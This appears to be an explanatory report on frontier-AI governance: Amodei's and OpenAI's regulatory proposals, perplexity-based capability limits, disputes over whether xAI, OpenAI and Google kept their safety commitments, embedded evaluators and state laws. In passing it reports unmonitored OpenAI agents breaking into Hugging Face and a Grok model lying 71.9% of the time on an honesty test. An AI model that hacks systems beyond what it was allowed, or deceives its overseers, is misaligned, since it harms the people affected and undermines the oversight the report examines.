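Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with nearly the same access as employees, in an arrangement modeled on bank supervision. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified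 agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values.

The law would cover only frontier developers. It would set a national minimum standard and leave states free to demand more in most areas. Amodei says voluntary measures aren't enough because one company that ignores them could endanger everyone. He compares the rules he wants with those for aircraft and medicines.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would constrain companies. He thinks a determined company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law and reveals little. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic itself keeps one framework for California's SB-53 and another that reflects its actual policy.

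### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

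Their reason for the first principle goes further than Amodei's. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so proof that a model is aligned would not be enough to justify building it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

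OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. A perfect predictor would score 1, and higher scores mean worse predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and the correct one after that 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

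*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, this means the average probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit for this score that they won't cross until they have, for example, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

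He lists four problems with the measure:

- Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability.

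How a developer divides text into tokens also affects the score. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models, at 0.819, only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would remove this difficulty.

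The omission of later training is more serious. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, despite almost three years of great progress between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all that progress. Developers held at such a limit would also have a strong reason to focus on reinforcement learning, the source of many faults in agents. The proposal therefore needs the other evaluations OpenAI insists on, but OpenAI hasn't yet said which ones.

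### Who would enforce the limits

| Question | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What binds a developer? | A law | Shared standards |
| What marks a threshold? | Capability, with no values yet | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no first value yet |
| Who checks? | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What follows a breach? | The authorities can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |

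Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out the gaps in OpenAI's column. OpenAI was more specific in May 2023, when it suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* a limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year and an international authority with inspection powers like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. A voluntary standard can start sooner than a law, and OpenAI has already contributed its own data. But without an enforcer, each company still can't be sure that its rivals will stop at the limit.

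Amodei's answer to that problem raises two others. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside evaluators would come from the same network of funders and associates as Anthropic. The exemption for smaller companies only partly answers the concern about capture, because a start-up would face the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. A capability limit, however, would hurt the leading company most, since it would have to wait while the others caught up. Rules on evaluators' funding and conflicts of interest would address doubts about their independence more directly than dropping them would.

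The other objection is that governments could abuse the power to stop a model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure before blocking anything. But the US government has already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military contracts, and an official who can stop a training run on safety grounds could threaten to do so to win a similar dispute. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make such a threat less effective if a court could hear the case before the delay harmed the developer.

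## Whether developers keep their promises and who can check

A developer can fail to keep a safety promise by breaking it, by reading it so narrowly that it doesn't apply, or by changing it before it takes effect. Outsiders can easily prove a change because the company publishes the new text, but a breach is harder to prove because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

### A broken limit and a rewritten one

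The clearest alleged breach is xAI's. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

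xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it works as an agent. xAI had left itself some room, however. In a passage that METR quotes, it describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", so it could deny that it had promised anything.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so the result barely shows that the model met the limit.

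In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause. The original policy had created pressure to play down models' abilities, but Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Gallagher reports that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. People can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep, even if the company does so openly.

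### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires a model that crosses a High threshold to have "robust and effective safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is deployed. The Midas Project alleged that these should have included safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse, and that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

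OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It defended the release by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without help. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

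Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the language was not ambiguous. The general rule partly supports them because it ties safeguards to crossing the High threshold and has no second condition. But it doesn't specify which safeguards each danger requires, so it can't settle the dispute by itself.

Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI's defence has a weakness, because a company that can't measure long-range autonomy can't show that a model lacks it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite this uncertainty. But six months later, with Astra, it tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. Between the two decisions, OpenAI agents that the company wasn't monitoring broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but it shows why a model skilled at hacking needs safeguards against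 its own behaviour. No independent body could have decided the question before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for this update.

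A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had done more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

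The timing makes that inference plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it. Comparing the two scores also exaggerates the effect of the update, since a mode built for hard reasoning should beat the ordinary model anyway. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Still, the framework's wording covers a large improvement in performance, whichever model produced it. If Google evaluated the update before launch, it may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders can't check without the results.

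### What the scorecards found

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored the compliance of all 16 based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but have good reasons not to describe its defences.

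By December 2025, METR counted 20 signatories of the Seoul pledge and 12 published frameworks. Nine of the 12 included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

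| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

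"Existential safety" here means readiness to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

The Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

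The Index credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework, and urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks before employees use a model widely. OpenAI has since described a safety review before internal use, so this criticism may be out of date.

Two of the 37 indicators partly measure a company's relations with the institute: whether it answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Both are among the ten indicators in one of the six domains. If the experts weighted all domains and indicators equally, the two would make up about 3% of the overall grade (2/10 × 1/6), too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

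A larger problem is that the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also can't easily tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has good ones but discloses little about them. OpenAI scored highest in the Index's Risk Assessment domain, which used evidence up to 3 June, and the next month its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade may have been a fair assessment of the tests OpenAI had published, but experts working from documents couldn't see whether anyone was watching a particular training run.

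### Risk reports and outside tests

Companies' own risk reports give more detail. Mowshowitz finds that those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts, which suggests they are more than advertising. But each company decides what to include.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were misaligned. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise know whether a gap in a report matters.

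Governments also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers who find that a model is good at hacking still can't tell whether the company applied the safeguards it had promised for such a model, unless they also see how the company made its decision.

Lack of time also limits what outside investigators can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

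### Embedded evaluators

In September, Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators, matching Anthropic's promise. With that access, an evaluator embedded in a company could compare the company's written framework with what its staff did.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if its work is honest, Accenture could be slow to criticise a valuable partner.

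In October Anthropic also gave employee-level access to METR, which has no such partnership. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, welcomed the step in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. But he said METR's team of six couldn't audit a frontier developer because they would struggle even to read all the internal documents open to them.

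OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
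| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, though each gets only what its own study needs. This lets them examine much more than a finished product, but they have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also says only two of the four seem to be allowed to interview employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations,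 that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may learn a lot about whether its models are aligned, but settling the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would require records of how staff interpreted the framework before the release. Those records are probably in the messages that the assessors can't read.

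The right to publish also affects how much the public learns. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and doesn't seek the right to approve whole reports.

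Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can say what it could not assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

### Employees who report problems

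Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the employees shared, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

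California's SB-53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among these recipients, so an employee has a weaker claim to protection for sending a confidential document to an evaluator than for sending it to the attorney general.

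### What the law requires

SB-53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires each developer to follow the framework it wrote. A company that promises to test every model therefore breaks the law if it skips one, but it would face much less legal risk if it had said only that it may test models. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

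Gallagher describes Anthropic's separate framework for SB-53 as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore remain voluntary. Gallagher also doubts that SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million deters anyone. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue early in 2026, and a company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

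The policy analyst Dean Ball defends the law's flexibility by arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to specify the best technical standards. That is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but it doesn't justify letting the company that must pass the tests also write and grade them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. An earlier version would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB-315 with these two among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect. All three could be vulnerable because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws.

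| Instrument | What it asks of the developer | Who enforces it | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-53 (California) | Publish a framework and comply with it | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
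| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
| White House Accord | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | No |

The EU's law goes further because it sets duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. Companies that sign its code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. These powers would be much harder to use against a model the company ran only on its own computers in California.

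The US government has also blocked models under export-control law, which isn't meant to enforce developers' safety promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, an export-control order suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The government can therefore stop a release quickly, but it didn't need to find that either company had broken a safety promise.

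California is testing whether older laws can hold a company to its promises. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has worked openly to understand and fix it.

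If Bonta wins, a company could lose much more for a false assurance than for breaching SB-53, but companies may respond by promising less. The state also has the commitments OpenAI made when it restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those commitments cover OpenAI's decisions around the break-in, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training.

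The White House Accord of 29 September creates no comparable legal duty, although NDTV Profit reports that Donald Trump called it "morally binding". ITPro reports that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for admitting its four assessors, so it has had some effect. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is easier to provide than someone with an employee's access.
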